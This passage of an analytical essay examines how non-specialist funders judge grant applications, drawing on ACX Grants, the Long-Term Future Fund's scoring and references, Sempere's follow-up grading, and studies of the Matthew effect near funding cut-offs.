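That is still higher than the NIH figure. Three of the five raters came from one circle of friends, which may have helped them agree. Alexander did not report how many proposals they rated or whether they discussed the proposals first.

Alexander took the correlation as a sign that he was "picking up something real". The evaluators weren't rating at random, but they might have agreed because they had learned the same methods and distrusted the same unfamiliar ideas. His own correlation of 0.15 is just as ambiguous, since a lay reader who noticed something important that all the biologists overlooked would also disagree with them. Only the grants' results could show whether the ratings were accurate, and Alexander's later reports don't compare the ratings with those results.

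Three proposals got the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest from another. Some of these disagreements were scientific. In others, both evaluators thought that an idea would make it possible to do remarkable things with viruses, but one was worried about bioterrorism. More expertise in biology wouldn't resolve a dispute like that, because the two already agree about what the research would achieve. The funder has to decide whether the benefit is worth the danger, and doesn't need to be a biologist to do that once someone has explained the danger.

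### What the scientists missed

The biology committee judged one project's science sound and recommended it. Alexander mentioned the project to Misha, a friend who invested his own money in startups. Misha asked why the team needed a grant at all, since a startup incubator known for funding its teams well had backed it a few years earlier. The incubator had probably lost faith in the team. Reports from that time also named an impressive executive whom more recent reports didn't mention.

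Misha may have been wrong, since executives leave for many reasons, and Alexander didn't say how the project turned out. But the question was good and required no knowledge of biology. A sixth biologist would have made the committee's average rating more reliable, but would probably have overlooked the same thing. Alexander recruited Misha as an evaluator, and kept discovering further considerations he hadn't known existed.

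Endorsements also misled Alexander. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the world's best-known biologists, was an advisor to one applicant's project, and Alexander was astonished that a project with his support would need money from a blogger. Then two more projects advised by Church applied. A committee member who had worked for Church explained that Church had a great many graduate students, was extremely nice and found it hard to say no.

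The public record supports this explanation. *One year, 1 lab, 16 spinouts* (DeFrancesco, 2019) counted 16 companies that Church co-founded in 2018 alone, and several more had added him to their scientific advisory boards. Church's own web page, *George M. Church's Tech Transfer, Advisory Roles, and Funding Sources*, lists his companies and the dates of his involvement, so anyone could have found the problem in a few minutes.

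An advisor's name is informative only if the advisor turns down weak projects more often than strong ones. Suppose half the projects that approach a professor are strong. If the professor agrees to advise 30 per cent of the strong ones and 5 per cent of the weak ones, a project with the professor's name on it has an 86 per cent chance of being strong. If the professor agrees to 90 per cent of the strong ones and 80 per cent of the weak ones, the chance is only 53 per cent. The second professor may be just as good at spotting weak projects, but a funder who sees only the name learns little from it. The funder can learn more by asking how many projects the advisor has taken on, how much time this one gets, and which of them the advisor would fund first.

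Alexander gave $50,000 to Ivy Natal, a company that Church advised and that was trying to turn ordinary cells into eggs and sperm. In 2025 it reported that it had switched on some of the necessary genes but had not completed the process, and it seemed from its website to be moving into cattle breeding. The only evaluator Alexander trusted to understand the report had recently started a competing company, so Alexander hoped the news was good but had no way to check.

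### Approvals that rest on other approvals

Some applicants told Alexander that Patrick Collison, a technology billionaire who also runs grant programmes, had given them part of their budget and wanted them to find the rest elsewhere. Alexander moved them to the top of the pile because Collison had approved them, but he tried to judge them independently, since otherwise Collison would have learned nothing from sending them to other funders. Then applicants began asking Alexander for token sums so that they could tell richer donors he was backing them.

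If every funder does this, a project can collect a long list of supporters when only the first few examined it. Suppose that strong and weak projects are equally common, and that each funder's private impression is right two times out of three. If the first two funders follow their own impressions and approve a project, the chance that it is strong rises to 80 per cent. A third funder would approve even with an unfavourable impression, because that cancels only one of the two approvals and leaves the chance at 67 per cent. The same is true of every later funder, so after five approvals the chance is still 80 per cent. Someone who took them for five independent judgments would put it at 97 per cent.

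A funder may also reject a proposal because it assumes another funder already has. Some of Alexander's experienced reviewers reasoned that a capable applicant would already have approached a larger, more suitable funder and been turned down. They recommended rejecting such projects even when they otherwise looked excellent, and Alexander did so in some marginal cases. But the larger funder may have had no one to read the proposal, or the applicant may never have heard of that funder.

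Alexander was nervous that others would rely on his judgment, and wrote his 2022 essay partly to warn them not to. But later that year, several of his grantees won much larger grants from the FTX Future Fund, a new fund with billions of dollars behind it. He hoped his approval had helped, and thought this might be the most important result of his programme, since it moved more money than his own grants had. By 2025 he was protecting the value of his approval. In *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025*, Alexander (2025) told people who wanted only the publicity that they could ask for $1, but that this might be harder to get than $5,000, because giving very small grants too freely would make his approval a weaker signal.

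When Alexander had no expert or other funder to follow, he felt drawn to credentials. He had always disliked hiring people for their universities, but he came to see why a manager who doesn't understand either candidate's specialism picks the one with the Harvard degree, who probably has at least basic competence. He then turned to rules of thumb, such as that a new social network won't replace Facebook. He recognised that a funder who relies on all this adds very little, because the fixed rule "FUND PRESTIGIOUS PEOPLE WHO OTHER PRESTIGIOUS PEOPLE LIKE" could produce the same decisions. To do better, a funder has to find good projects that lack the usual signs of quality, and Alexander warned that most attempts to do so fail.

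### What happened to the alignment proposals

In 2021 Alexander hardly had to judge alignment research. The Long-Term Future Fund, a specialist fund, offered to evaluate every AI-related application and pay for the good ones, so he passed them on without considering them further. Another donor offered to look at whatever the fund turned down. Alexander thought his own money was better spent on other fields anyway, because alignment had several rich funders at the time and global poverty always needed more. If he had equally good proposals in both, he could fund the poverty one and send the alignment one to the specialists.

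The arrangement did not cover the next round, in early 2024, when Alexander funded 33 projects for $1.35 million, according to Manifund. He announced that he had turned down several alignment proposals because he couldn't fully evaluate them, and he suggested that the applicants try a grant programme at OpenAI. He had no referee for these proposals, so the rejections were not evidence about their quality. He explained this carefully, but a later funder who reasoned as his reviewers had in 2021 could still have counted the rejections against the proposals.

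Alexander had a rule against funding alignment projects in that round but broke it twice. He gave $40,000 to a workshop that planned to pass the money on to promising participants, and $59,000 to Apart Research, which trains and supports new alignment researchers. He liked the workshop partly because he could leave the choice of research to its organisers. A year later he reported that the workshop had taken place and that Apart published figures on its own impact. Neither fact shows whether the research was good, so although he had left the technical judgment to people better able to make it, he still needed a way to tell whether they had judged well.

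### The view from 2025

By 2025 the two rounds had cost about $3 million. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Alexander reviewed 73 projects, including a few funded by other donors, and drew some lessons.

Scott Alexander was disappointed to find that people with good credentials, working in conventional ways, had usually done better than the unknown outsiders he had hoped to discover. His main example was Innovate Animal Ag, which helped persuade an American egg producer to adopt technology that avoids killing newly hatched male chicks. Its founder had a Yale degree and had been an engineer at Google. Several readers of his blog with promising startup ideas had floundered. The big exception was Manifold, a prediction market. He gave it $20,000 in 2021, and investors later valued it at $22 million.

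This comparison covers only applicants Alexander funded, so it can't show how well credentials predict success among all applicants. It suggests that he set the bar too low for outsiders. If he had judged both groups correctly, the weakest outsider he funded would have been about as promising as the weakest applicant he funded who had credentials. Well-connected applicants also get money elsewhere more easily. Open Philanthropy was already funding Innovate Animal Ag, which might have succeeded without Alexander's grant, though he thought it had needed more money.

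His second lesson was that when he liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off, his doubt almost always proved correct. For example, he gave $100,000 to RaDVaC, a group that published designs for vaccines people could make in their own laboratories. He knew at the time that it had no regulatory approval and probably never would. By 2025 he had found no public news of it since 2022, and thought he should have predicted this.

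A lay reviewer can raise doubts of this sort, since Alexander needed no immunology to wonder who would be allowed to use the vaccine. But most ambitious projects stall, and if 80 per cent of them do, someone who doubts projects at random will be right 80 per cent of the time. To tell whether his doubts helped predict which projects would stall, we would need to know how often the projects he didn't doubt also stalled, and he gave no figures. People also tend to remember the doubts that came true. One doubt he recorded in 2021, that counties would ignore even a perfect tool for assessing land values, is still unresolved. The company that grew out of the grant has raised $14 million, but the founders' larger aim, a tax on land, still depends on governments.

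Alexander's evidence for all of this was weak, as he partly acknowledged. He had chosen the grants, knew the applicants' credentials and judged the results himself. He received no update on at least 17 of the 73 projects, and most of the other reports were in the grantees' own words. In 2022 he had asked grantees to rate their progress out of 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected", and the average was 6.5. Either the projects had gone unusually well, or the grantees had expected too little or rated their progress too generously. One rating of 10 was for a project on software for testing drug trial designs. Its founders later abandoned it for AI safety research, and Alexander welcomed the change, so it's hard to say whether that grant succeeded.

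He was least sure about the science grants. Many grantees could point to published papers, but he couldn't tell whether the papers had changed anything. One grant produced a survey of public attitudes to trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He thought the paper was great but found its effect hard to measure. Most alignment grants also end in a paper, and a lay funder may not even be able to tell whether it is sound.

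Independent judges might not have settled these questions either. In 2023 Alexander and Manifold tried a scheme in which investors paid for 18 small forecasting projects and five judges, including Alexander, decided six months later what each had been worth. For one unfinished project, four judges recommended fairly small sums and the fifth recommended $50,000, giving a median of $1,000. Alexander reported in *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* (2023) that only one project repaid its investors at the judges' median values, or three after the organisers raised two of their offers. The investors had put the most money, $8,000, into a project that the judges didn't particularly want. They predicted the judgments badly even though they had money at stake and knew who the judges would be. Manifund, which grew out of Manifold, concluded in *What happened to impact markets?* (2026) that such schemes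 weren't worth the complication on a small scale.

### Clear writing

Alexander also found that applicants who wrote well tended to succeed, while those who were hard to understand did worse even when their ideas seemed good. He called this lesson self-serving, since he is a writer.

Alexander's examples of bad applications suggest why this might be true. A typical one explained at length why depression is a serious disease, then added a sentence or two about fighting it with some kind of web app. Another proposed a network to encourage talented people without explaining how it would find them. These applications suffered more from the lack of a plan than from poor prose. Alexander thought some applicants didn't understand that somebody has to take the money and do a specific thing with it. A lay reviewer can check for a plan in any field, including alignment, by asking what the applicant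 will do in the first month.

Clear writing is weaker evidence of technical quality. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clarity helped explain which conference papers other researchers cited, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment, clear abstracts made lay readers more confident without making them more accurate. Alexander faces a further difficulty because good writers also send better progress reports. He worried that lobbyists might have impressed him because they were good at sounding successful, and the same could be true of anyone who writes well. Clear prose also takes less effort to produce than it did in 2021, now that AI models can write applications.

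Speed may be harder to fake. Alexander once asked two or three teams about something he needed, and Manifold had built it before some of the others replied. He began to look for people who worked this fast, although he admitted that he sometimes took a week or two to answer email himself.

### The 2025 round

*ACX Grants Results 2025* (Alexander, 2025) announced 42 grants from 654 applications, about 6 per cent. The application form took 15 to 30 minutes to fill in. Alexander now had named evaluators for each field, including three for AI, and he consulted the alignment researchers Neel Nanda and Alex Turner. The grants they helped make possible included $15,000 for Adam Morris to train language models to report accurately how they reach decisions.

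Even so, a funder with many experts can lack one suited to a particular proposal. Alexander rejected some proposals because his team couldn't examine them in enough depth, although about 100 people had offered to help. He didn't use them because no proposal clearly matched their expertise.

Early results sometimes made up for this. Alexander regularly received proposals for software to detect fabricated data, and didn't always expect them to succeed. Markus Englund had already built such a tool and run it on 92 published papers. It had found irregularities in five, which had led to two published corrections and probably a retraction. Alexander didn't need to understand the software to see that journals had acted on its findings, and he gave Englund $50,000 to scan 20,000 more papers.

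Two of the 42 grants went to projects run by Alexander's evaluators, one of whom was a friend, and he brought in an outside funder to help pay for both. Alexander has since taken on the same role for another funder. In April 2026, he announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recent rounds had concentrated on AI.

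## The Long-Term Future Fund: references and past work

In 2021, Scott Alexander passed his AI applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers knew far more about alignment than he did but also depended on other people's judgment. The fund belonged to EA Funds, which pools donations and lets managers choose the recipients. At that time the managers were volunteers with other jobs. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI, ran the fund at first and gave mostly to established organisations. In late 2018 a new team began making small grants to individuals, many of them little known, and explaining its reasons at length.

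In the largest of its early rounds, the team gave $875,150 to 21 recipients, including a forecasting website, a biosecurity meeting and a community centre in Moscow (EA Funds, *April 2019*, 2019). Only four of the grants, worth $30,000 each, paid individuals to do technical alignment research.

### How the managers chose

Almost 100 people and groups applied, and the managers had about a month to decide. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, explained the procedure in a forum discussion, *Long-Term Future Fund* (Habryka, 2019). The five managers and two advisers could each score every application from −5 to +5, mostly without consulting the others. The managers then held video calls to discuss every application that at least one person liked, interviewed some applicants, contacted referees and revised their scores. Almost every application they funded had at least two fairly strong supporters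 and a total score above 3.

Some managers disliked the result, and Habryka thought that adding up scores favoured projects everyone found vaguely good. A project that five managers each score 1 gets the same total as one that two managers score 4 and three score −1, but only the second has strong supporters. Halfway through the month, the team tried another method. Each manager proposed how to spend 15 per cent of the budget, largely at their own discretion, though colleagues could veto grants. Each also proposed how to spend 45 per cent of the budget, and the fund added up those proposals until the money ran out.

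The new method added one grant and removed another. That is only weak evidence that the choices were sound, because the same people had already spent weeks discussing the same applications.

The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the public explanation. Habryka tried to give his real reasons, even when he could have found ones that were easier to defend, and he listed his doubts. But readers never saw a similar explanation from the manager least in favor of the grant.

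### What carried four of the grants

Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, wanted to spend less time teaching and more on alignment. He worked on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. With a good impact measure, a system built to make as many paperclips as possible would make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone.

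Habryka admired the way Turner worked. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early and soon produced new results. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to help with the core problems of alignment, and various researchers he had talked to agreed. Other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and he wrote that without their endorsement he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large.

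Turner's track record had persuaded Habryka about Turner himself, and the endorsements outweighed Habryka's own doubts about the research. They didn't show that the field approved of impact measures, since he had heard from researchers on both sides. By 2025 Turner was one of the alignment researchers Alexander consulted about ACX Grants. This supports Habryka's judgment of Turner but doesn't resolve his doubt about impact measures.

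Anand Srinivasan hoped to work out what a given AI system can and cannot represent. Researchers might then be able to prove, for example, that a program built to play Go cannot form a plan to seize power. Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended him, had founded a software company with him, and Srinivasan had managed six engineers there for two years. Few referees know an applicant that well, but a former business partner has reason to be partial, and managing engineers is a different skill from proving theorems about AI systems.

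Zhu recommended three of the four research grants for nearly the same reasons. He said that the research was promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the applicant. He could also cite a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI, for one of the applicants, David Girardo. Girardo proposed to study how minds build up layers of abstraction. In all three cases Zhu said that MIRI researchers would assess the work, so Girardo's referee and his judges would come from the same organisation. Anyone who shared the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisors about MIRI's research would have learned little from a favourable assessment.

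Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000 mainly because of his past work. The videos on his own channel were public and averaged about 20,000 views. A lay donor could have checked almost everything in the case for the grant except whether his explanations were accurate.

### Applicants nobody could vouch for

Habryka gave several reasons for rejecting applications. Some applicants planned something very ambitious with few resources, or had earlier work that he thought wasn't good enough for what they proposed. Others hadn't considered how their project might do harm. Some had apparently sent a barely relevant application to many funders, and some described their plans so unclearly that he couldn't follow them. The fund also refused requests for less than $10,000, partly because he estimated that each grant cost about $2,000 to administer.

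The first reason on his list was that he couldn't assess some applicants without spending time he didn't have, even though their plans seemed good. A later manager described a similar group, whose projects would be worthwhile only if carried out exceptionally well. These applicants had no track record in the area and no references "that I trust to be calibrated". A calibrated referee's confidence matches the results, so about 70 per cent of the people they give a 70 per cent chance of success do succeed.

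More often, this manager rejected applications because the project wouldn't matter enough even if it went well. The manager was also more lenient with people moving into AI safety from other subjects, who didn't need a record in the field. The manager looked instead at how impressive their earlier work was by the standards of their own discipline, what their references said and whether their proposal made sense.

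Several people in the 2019 discussion objected that this gave an advantage to applicants with contacts. One said that living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, shouldn't be a key part of getting a grant. Another suggested judging proposals without the applicants' names if the managers had no time to investigate strangers.

Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written about. He said it mattered more whether someone he trusted knew them or whether they had shown good judgment in public, such as on internet forums. For the large majority of applications, someone on the team did know the applicant. EA Funds had also chosen the managers partly because they knew different people. These answers are reasonable, but they describe a wider network rather than an open competition. A capable researcher who had never met anyone in effective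 altruism or written on its forums would still have been unknown to the managers.

Habryka estimated that checking a stranger properly would take at least another five hours, and often ten. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. Investigating 50 strangers would therefore take 250 to 500 hours, and the managers already had full-time jobs. One commenter thought it reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to distribute nearly $1 million. Another proposed spending about 5 per cent of the fund's money on staff, or roughly $44,000 in that round. Habryka agreed that more people should be assessing grants, but doubted that the fund could easily find available people with good judgment.

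Rejecting an applicant whom nobody can vouch for can be reasonable and still unfair to them. Suppose half of all applicants are capable of doing what they propose, and the fund wants to be at least 70 per cent confident before it pays. A favourable reference that is four times as likely for a capable applicant as for an incapable one raises the chance that the applicant is capable from 50 to 80 per cent, which is enough for a grant. An equally capable applicant without a reference stays at 50 per cent and gets nothing. The fund never finds out what that applicant would have done, so it can't discover the mistake from its own record.

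Habryka found interviews a poor guide because applicants try to look good while the interviewer tries to see past it. He said he would usually learn more from working with someone on a problem for a few hours. A funder could pay a promising stranger to spend a day on a small piece of the proposed research. A non-specialist would still need someone to judge the result, but that person wouldn't need to know the applicant.

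### How the grants turned out

Two years later, Nuño Sempere looked up the outcomes of the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April round, suggested the project. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* grades 23 grants and leaves out five more, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Grade | Grants | Money | Average grant |
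|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent) did at least as well as expected, or 11 of 17 (65 per cent) if we leave out the six with very little information. Those 11 grants received a smaller share of the money, 41 per cent, because the grants Sempere could find little about were larger than average. He described the result as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent and found it intuitively disappointing, though he added that it might be right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of rare successes.

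Leaving out the six unclear grants assumes that they succeeded about as often as the rest. Counting them as failures is probably too harsh. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees he had found little about, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six succeeded, the success rate for the 23 grants would be 74 per cent. With the five grants he left out, the rate for all 28 could be anywhere between 39 and 79 per cent.

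Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because Sempere judged each grant against the managers' stated purpose for it. A modest project that did what it promised could therefore get a better grade than an ambitious one that fell short but achieved more. Of the 17 grants with enough information, six did better than expected, five as expected and six worse. Accurate expectations would produce roughly this split whether the managers had expected a lot or very little, so it doesn't show how much good the grants did or whether other applicants would have done more.

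The most useful finding for a non-specialist reviewer is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to Sempere to have done much better than the others. He suggested that people often start working on something unpaid and get a grant only after showing they can do it. Miles is a clear example. Past work of the same kind is a narrower track record than a good degree or a job at a well-known company, and a lay reviewer can often recognise it. But relying on it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

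Sempere didn't publish the numbers behind this finding, and his method may have exaggerated it. He relied mostly on brief searches of Google and two forums. People who had published before a grant were probably more likely to publish afterwards, so he would have found more of their output even if the others had achieved just as much. He also knew the grantees' past work when he graded them. In the forum discussion of his results, he said researchers who did badly seemed to have had less definite plans, but admitted that he might be calling their plans less definite because they had failed.

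Sempere was the only grader, and he had seen the public explanations of the grants but not the applications. He kept most of the grades private, since a mistaken one could hurt a grantee who had taken a reasonable risk, and published two as examples. Miles's videos had risen from about 20,000 views each to 107,000, at less than ten cents a view, and Sempere graded that grant more successful than expected. But he noted that its value depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure. He graded the $50,000 grant to the Moscow community centre as successful as expected, relying mainly on its organiser's account.

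Neither example is technical research. There is no public grade for Turner, Srinivasan or Girardo, so we can't tell from the follow-up whether endorsements had identified good alignment work. The follow-up is better evidence that past work predicts whether people will produce something than that past work predicts whether the result will make AI safer.

### Later evaluations

Nobody appears to have published a similar grading of a whole later round. Critics have picked out individual grants, such as $100,000 in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system, but a few surprising grants are weak evidence about the average one.

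In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can, which advises donors, recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and assigned it half the budget of a new fund of its own for reducing catastrophic risks. One of its main findings was that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants. That is a good reason to donate to the fund, but it isn't evidence that the managers picked the best applicants.

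The managers have since announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they decided to step back and close the fund. In August 2026 EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose full-time managers should have more time to investigate applicants they don't know. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* doesn't extend the 2023 recommendation to the successor, because the team is new and the remit is slightly different. Giving What We Can will probably evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once it has a track record.

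### What a reference is worth

Evidence from outside alignment gives a better idea of how much references can predict. *A Meta-Analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) combined many studies and found that students with stronger letters tended to do better afterwards, but the relationships were modest. If the correlation between letters and later performance were 0.2, for example, the student with the stronger letter would do better in about 56 of every 100 pairs.

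When test scores and earlier grades were already available, recommendation letters added almost nothing to most predictions. The main exception was predicting whether students finished their degrees. Finishing takes persistence as well as ability, and a teacher who has watched a student work for a year may have seen persistence that grades don't show. Persistence also matters for someone who wants to spend six months doing research alone. References may add more for alignment applicants than for students, because many applicants have no standard scores for a funder to compare. But most letter writers have taught the student, while a referee in a small field may know an applicant only from conversation.

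Who picks the referee also matters. The Australian Research Council used to let applicants nominate some of their own reviewers. Marsh, Bond and Jayasinghe (2007), in *Peer Review Process*, found that these reviewers gave higher and less reliable scores than the ones the council chose. A funder could correct for the higher scores by subtracting the average difference, but the corrected scores would still be less reliable.

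Habryka avoided this problem in Turner's case by choosing whom to ask himself. He came closer to it with another grant, which gave Connor Flexman $20,000 for independent research. John Salvatier, who was developing ways for experts to pass on their skills, strongly recommended Flexman. Salvatier was already working with Flexman and had asked the fund for money to hire him. Habryka disclosed this, and also that he and Flexman lived in the same house. He paid Flexman directly, so that Flexman could move to other research if the collaboration with Salvatier went badly.

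A referee's praise means more if it compares the applicant with other people. "The second best of the eight students I have supervised" is more informative than "excellent", which the referee might say of every student. When one applicant came with a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, who runs his own grant programme, Habryka counted it in the applicant's favour but gave it less weight because he didn't know how readily Cowen gave referrals. Alexander had the same problem with George Church.

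A funder can also track how a referee's past recommendations turned out. It can ask each referee for the probability p that an applicant will finish a specific piece of work by a specific date, and later score the answer as (p − o)², where o is 1 if the applicant finished on time and 0 if not. The average of these scores is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

If half of all applicants finish, a referee who says 50 per cent about everyone is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but doesn't help the funder choose between applicants. A referee who says 80 per cent about half of the applicants and 20 per cent about the other half, and is right at those rates, is just as well calibrated and scores 0.16. The funder therefore needs a referee who is well calibrated and can also distinguish applicants who will finish from those who won't.

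Scoring also gives referees a reason to be honest. If a referee privately believes that the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when p equals q. A referee who believes that an applicant has a 50 per cent chance but says 90 per cent worsens their expected score by 0.16. The method works only if referees care about their scores, perhaps because the funder will stop listening to those with bad ones. A referee who badly wants a friend to get a grant may accept a worse score. A useful record would also take years to build, and it is much easier to check whether a piece of work was finished than whether it reduced the risk from AI.

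Referees have a stronger reason to be careful when they would lose something they value by being wrong. Salvatier would have lost time if Flexman had been a poor collaborator, although he also stood to gain a colleague paid by someone else. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund gave up more when they endorsed the Transformative AI Fund by passing it roughly $1 million of their fund's remaining money. Giving What We Can counted this as a good sign, because the managers could have made grants with the money themselves. But they were about to stop running the fund, and spending the money well would have taken time they no longer wanted to give.

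## Grants near the cut-off: what a track record measures

Sempere's impression was that Long-Term Future Fund grantees did better when they had already done similar work. But a researcher may have a good track record partly because an earlier funder paid for the work. To separate ability from the effect of earlier funding, we would need to compare equally able researchers, only some of whom won grants.

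Funders create two similar groups when they rank applicants and stop where the money runs out: the people just above the line and the people just below it. If a funder can afford 20 grants, the applicants ranked 20th and 21st probably differ very little, and other reviewers might well have reversed them. If people just above the line go on to have much better careers than people just below it, the grant is the likely reason, because ability alone should make outcomes rise gradually with rank. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design. It needs many applicants, and it measures the effect of a grant on people near the line, not on the best or worst applicants.

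### Dutch early-career grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to the main Dutch grants for young scientists. Recent PhDs compete for an early-career grant of €250,000 and can later compete for a mid-career grant of up to €800,000. The cut-off is sharp because every winner has a higher score than every loser.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
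|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

The chance of winning a mid-career grant didn't differ significantly between any other neighbouring ranks, so the narrow winners probably weren't just better scientists. After four years, they had received an average of €40,000 more than the narrow losers from four large Dutch and European grant schemes, not counting the first grant. After eight years the gap had grown to €180,000, and the narrow winners had received more than twice as much as the narrow losers.

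Sociologists call this compounding of early success the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in publications, citations or the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each). This is evidence against the explanation that the first grant paid for better research, which later reviewers then rewarded. The grant itself may have impressed reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

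The losers also applied less often, and not because they had left academia or the country. The table implies that among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 25 per cent of the narrow losers and 44 per cent of the narrow winners got one. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a grant instead of 10, so applying less often would explain 30 per cent of the gap between the groups. If we instead lower the winners' application rate to the losers' 40 per cent, it explains 52 per cent. Both figures assume that the people who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did.

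British data show a similar pattern. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of Medical Research Council awards with 406 unsuccessful finalists, adjusting for measured differences between them instead of using a cut-off. The winners had more research income afterwards, but the two groups did not differ significantly overall in publications or citations. Among women, however, winners received more citations than unsuccessful finalists.

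### Narrow losers who carried on

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied to NIH between 1990 and 2005 for its standard research grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average. They compared 561 applicants who narrowly won the grant with 623 who narrowly missed it. Beforehand, the two groups did not differ significantly on eleven measures, including earlier publications and the reputation of their universities.

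Scientists who narrowly missed a grant were about 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear permanently from NIH's records over the next ten years. Some of them may have continued their research with other money. The losers who remained published about as many papers as the winners, although they had received $290,000 less from NIH in the first five years. Of the papers they published in those five years, 16.1 per cent were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers.

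The narrow losers may have done better because failure taught them something or made them work harder, or because the weaker ones gave up and left a stronger group behind. To test the second explanation, Wang, Jones and Wang removed narrow winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained. They removed the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, which raised the hit rate of the remaining winners as much as possible. The losers were still ahead, so the researchers concluded that weaker losers giving up couldn't by itself explain the difference.

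Selection alone can produce a result that passes this test, even though the test looks severe. Suppose ten narrow winners and ten narrow losers go on to do work worth 1 to 10 points, with one person in each group at each value, so the grant has made no difference. Eight winners apply again regardless of how their work has gone, leaving out those with 4 and 9 points. Only the four best losers, with 7 to 10 points, apply again. The returning losers average 8.5 points and the returning winners 5.25. Removing the four weakest returning winners makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' average only to 7.75, which is still below the losers' average.

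Traag, Brady and colleagues raised this objection in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (2025), after repeating both studies with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among people near the cut-off who applied again five years later, those who had been rejected the first time did have more highly cited work. But the difference disappeared when the researchers counted everyone who had originally applied, and no funder's data showed it over ten years. In a public review of the paper, a referee added that one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to account for the whole effect. Wang, Jones and Wang's study partly answers the objection, because they found the same advantage among everyone who was still publishing, but people who keep publishing are also a selected group. A reviewer therefore has little reason to treat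 an early rejection as a good sign.

The evidence for the Matthew effect was stronger, though the effect was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Near the cut-off, 20 per cent of earlier winners and 18 per cent of earlier losers won a later grant, a difference that could be due to chance. A statistical model of all the applications gave clearer evidence that winners applied again more often. An applicant of average quality had an estimated 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years after a success, compared with 29 per cent after a rejection. Traag and colleagues found no consistent sign that reviewers gave earlier winners higher scores. However, they had data only on new applications to the same funder, so they may have missed losers who applied elsewhere.

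One easy remedy may be to tell rejected applicants how close they came and encourage the strongest to try again. Traag recommends this in RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*, a summary from the institute that ran the study.

### Counting the same luck twice

Luck near the funding line affects how many grants people can list on their CVs. In the Dutch competition, counting only early-career and mid-career grants, 26 of every 100 narrow winners end up with two grants and 74 with one. Of every 100 narrow losers, 10 end up with one grant and 90 with none. A later reviewer who ranked these people by grants won would never put a loser above a winner, although the first reviewers had given them nearly identical scores and their publications showed no jump at the funding line.

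The second grant looks like a second favourable judgment, but some of the winners got it only because they had won the first. The same luck can also help them get a professorship. A reviewer who adds up grants, prizes and job titles is counting one lucky decision several times, like a donor who treats a chain of copied approvals as independent.

Track records aren't mostly luck, though. The €180,000 gap at the line was 40 per cent of the gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked applicants, so most of the inequality had other causes. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* acknowledges that some concentration of grants is to be expected if researchers differ in quality.

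In the Dutch results, narrowly winning a grant changed people's later funding and job titles but had no visible effect on their papers. This suggests that reviewers can reduce the influence of past luck by looking at what an applicant has produced and ignoring who funded it. Some luck will remain, because conference acceptance is also a noisy credential, and someone who gave up research after a rejection will have produced nothing to look at.

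### How well past output predicts later output

There is good evidence that applicants' past output predicts the citation impact of their funded work. *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact* (Kaltman, Evans and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,492 heart research grants from one of NIH's institutes. Applicants' productivity over the previous five years predicted the citation impact per million dollars of the work the grants funded, but the review panels' rankings did not. Li and Agha, who studied about 90 times as many grants, found that panel scores did add information to the applicant's record, so the heart panels may not have been useless. But a funder who can't judge proposals would have done better with the applicants' records than with the heart panels' rankings.

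This result also partly reflects past luck. Kaltman and colleagues measured productivity partly by counting papers that the same institute had supported, so an applicant who had won its grants before had more chances to score well than one funded by other sources.

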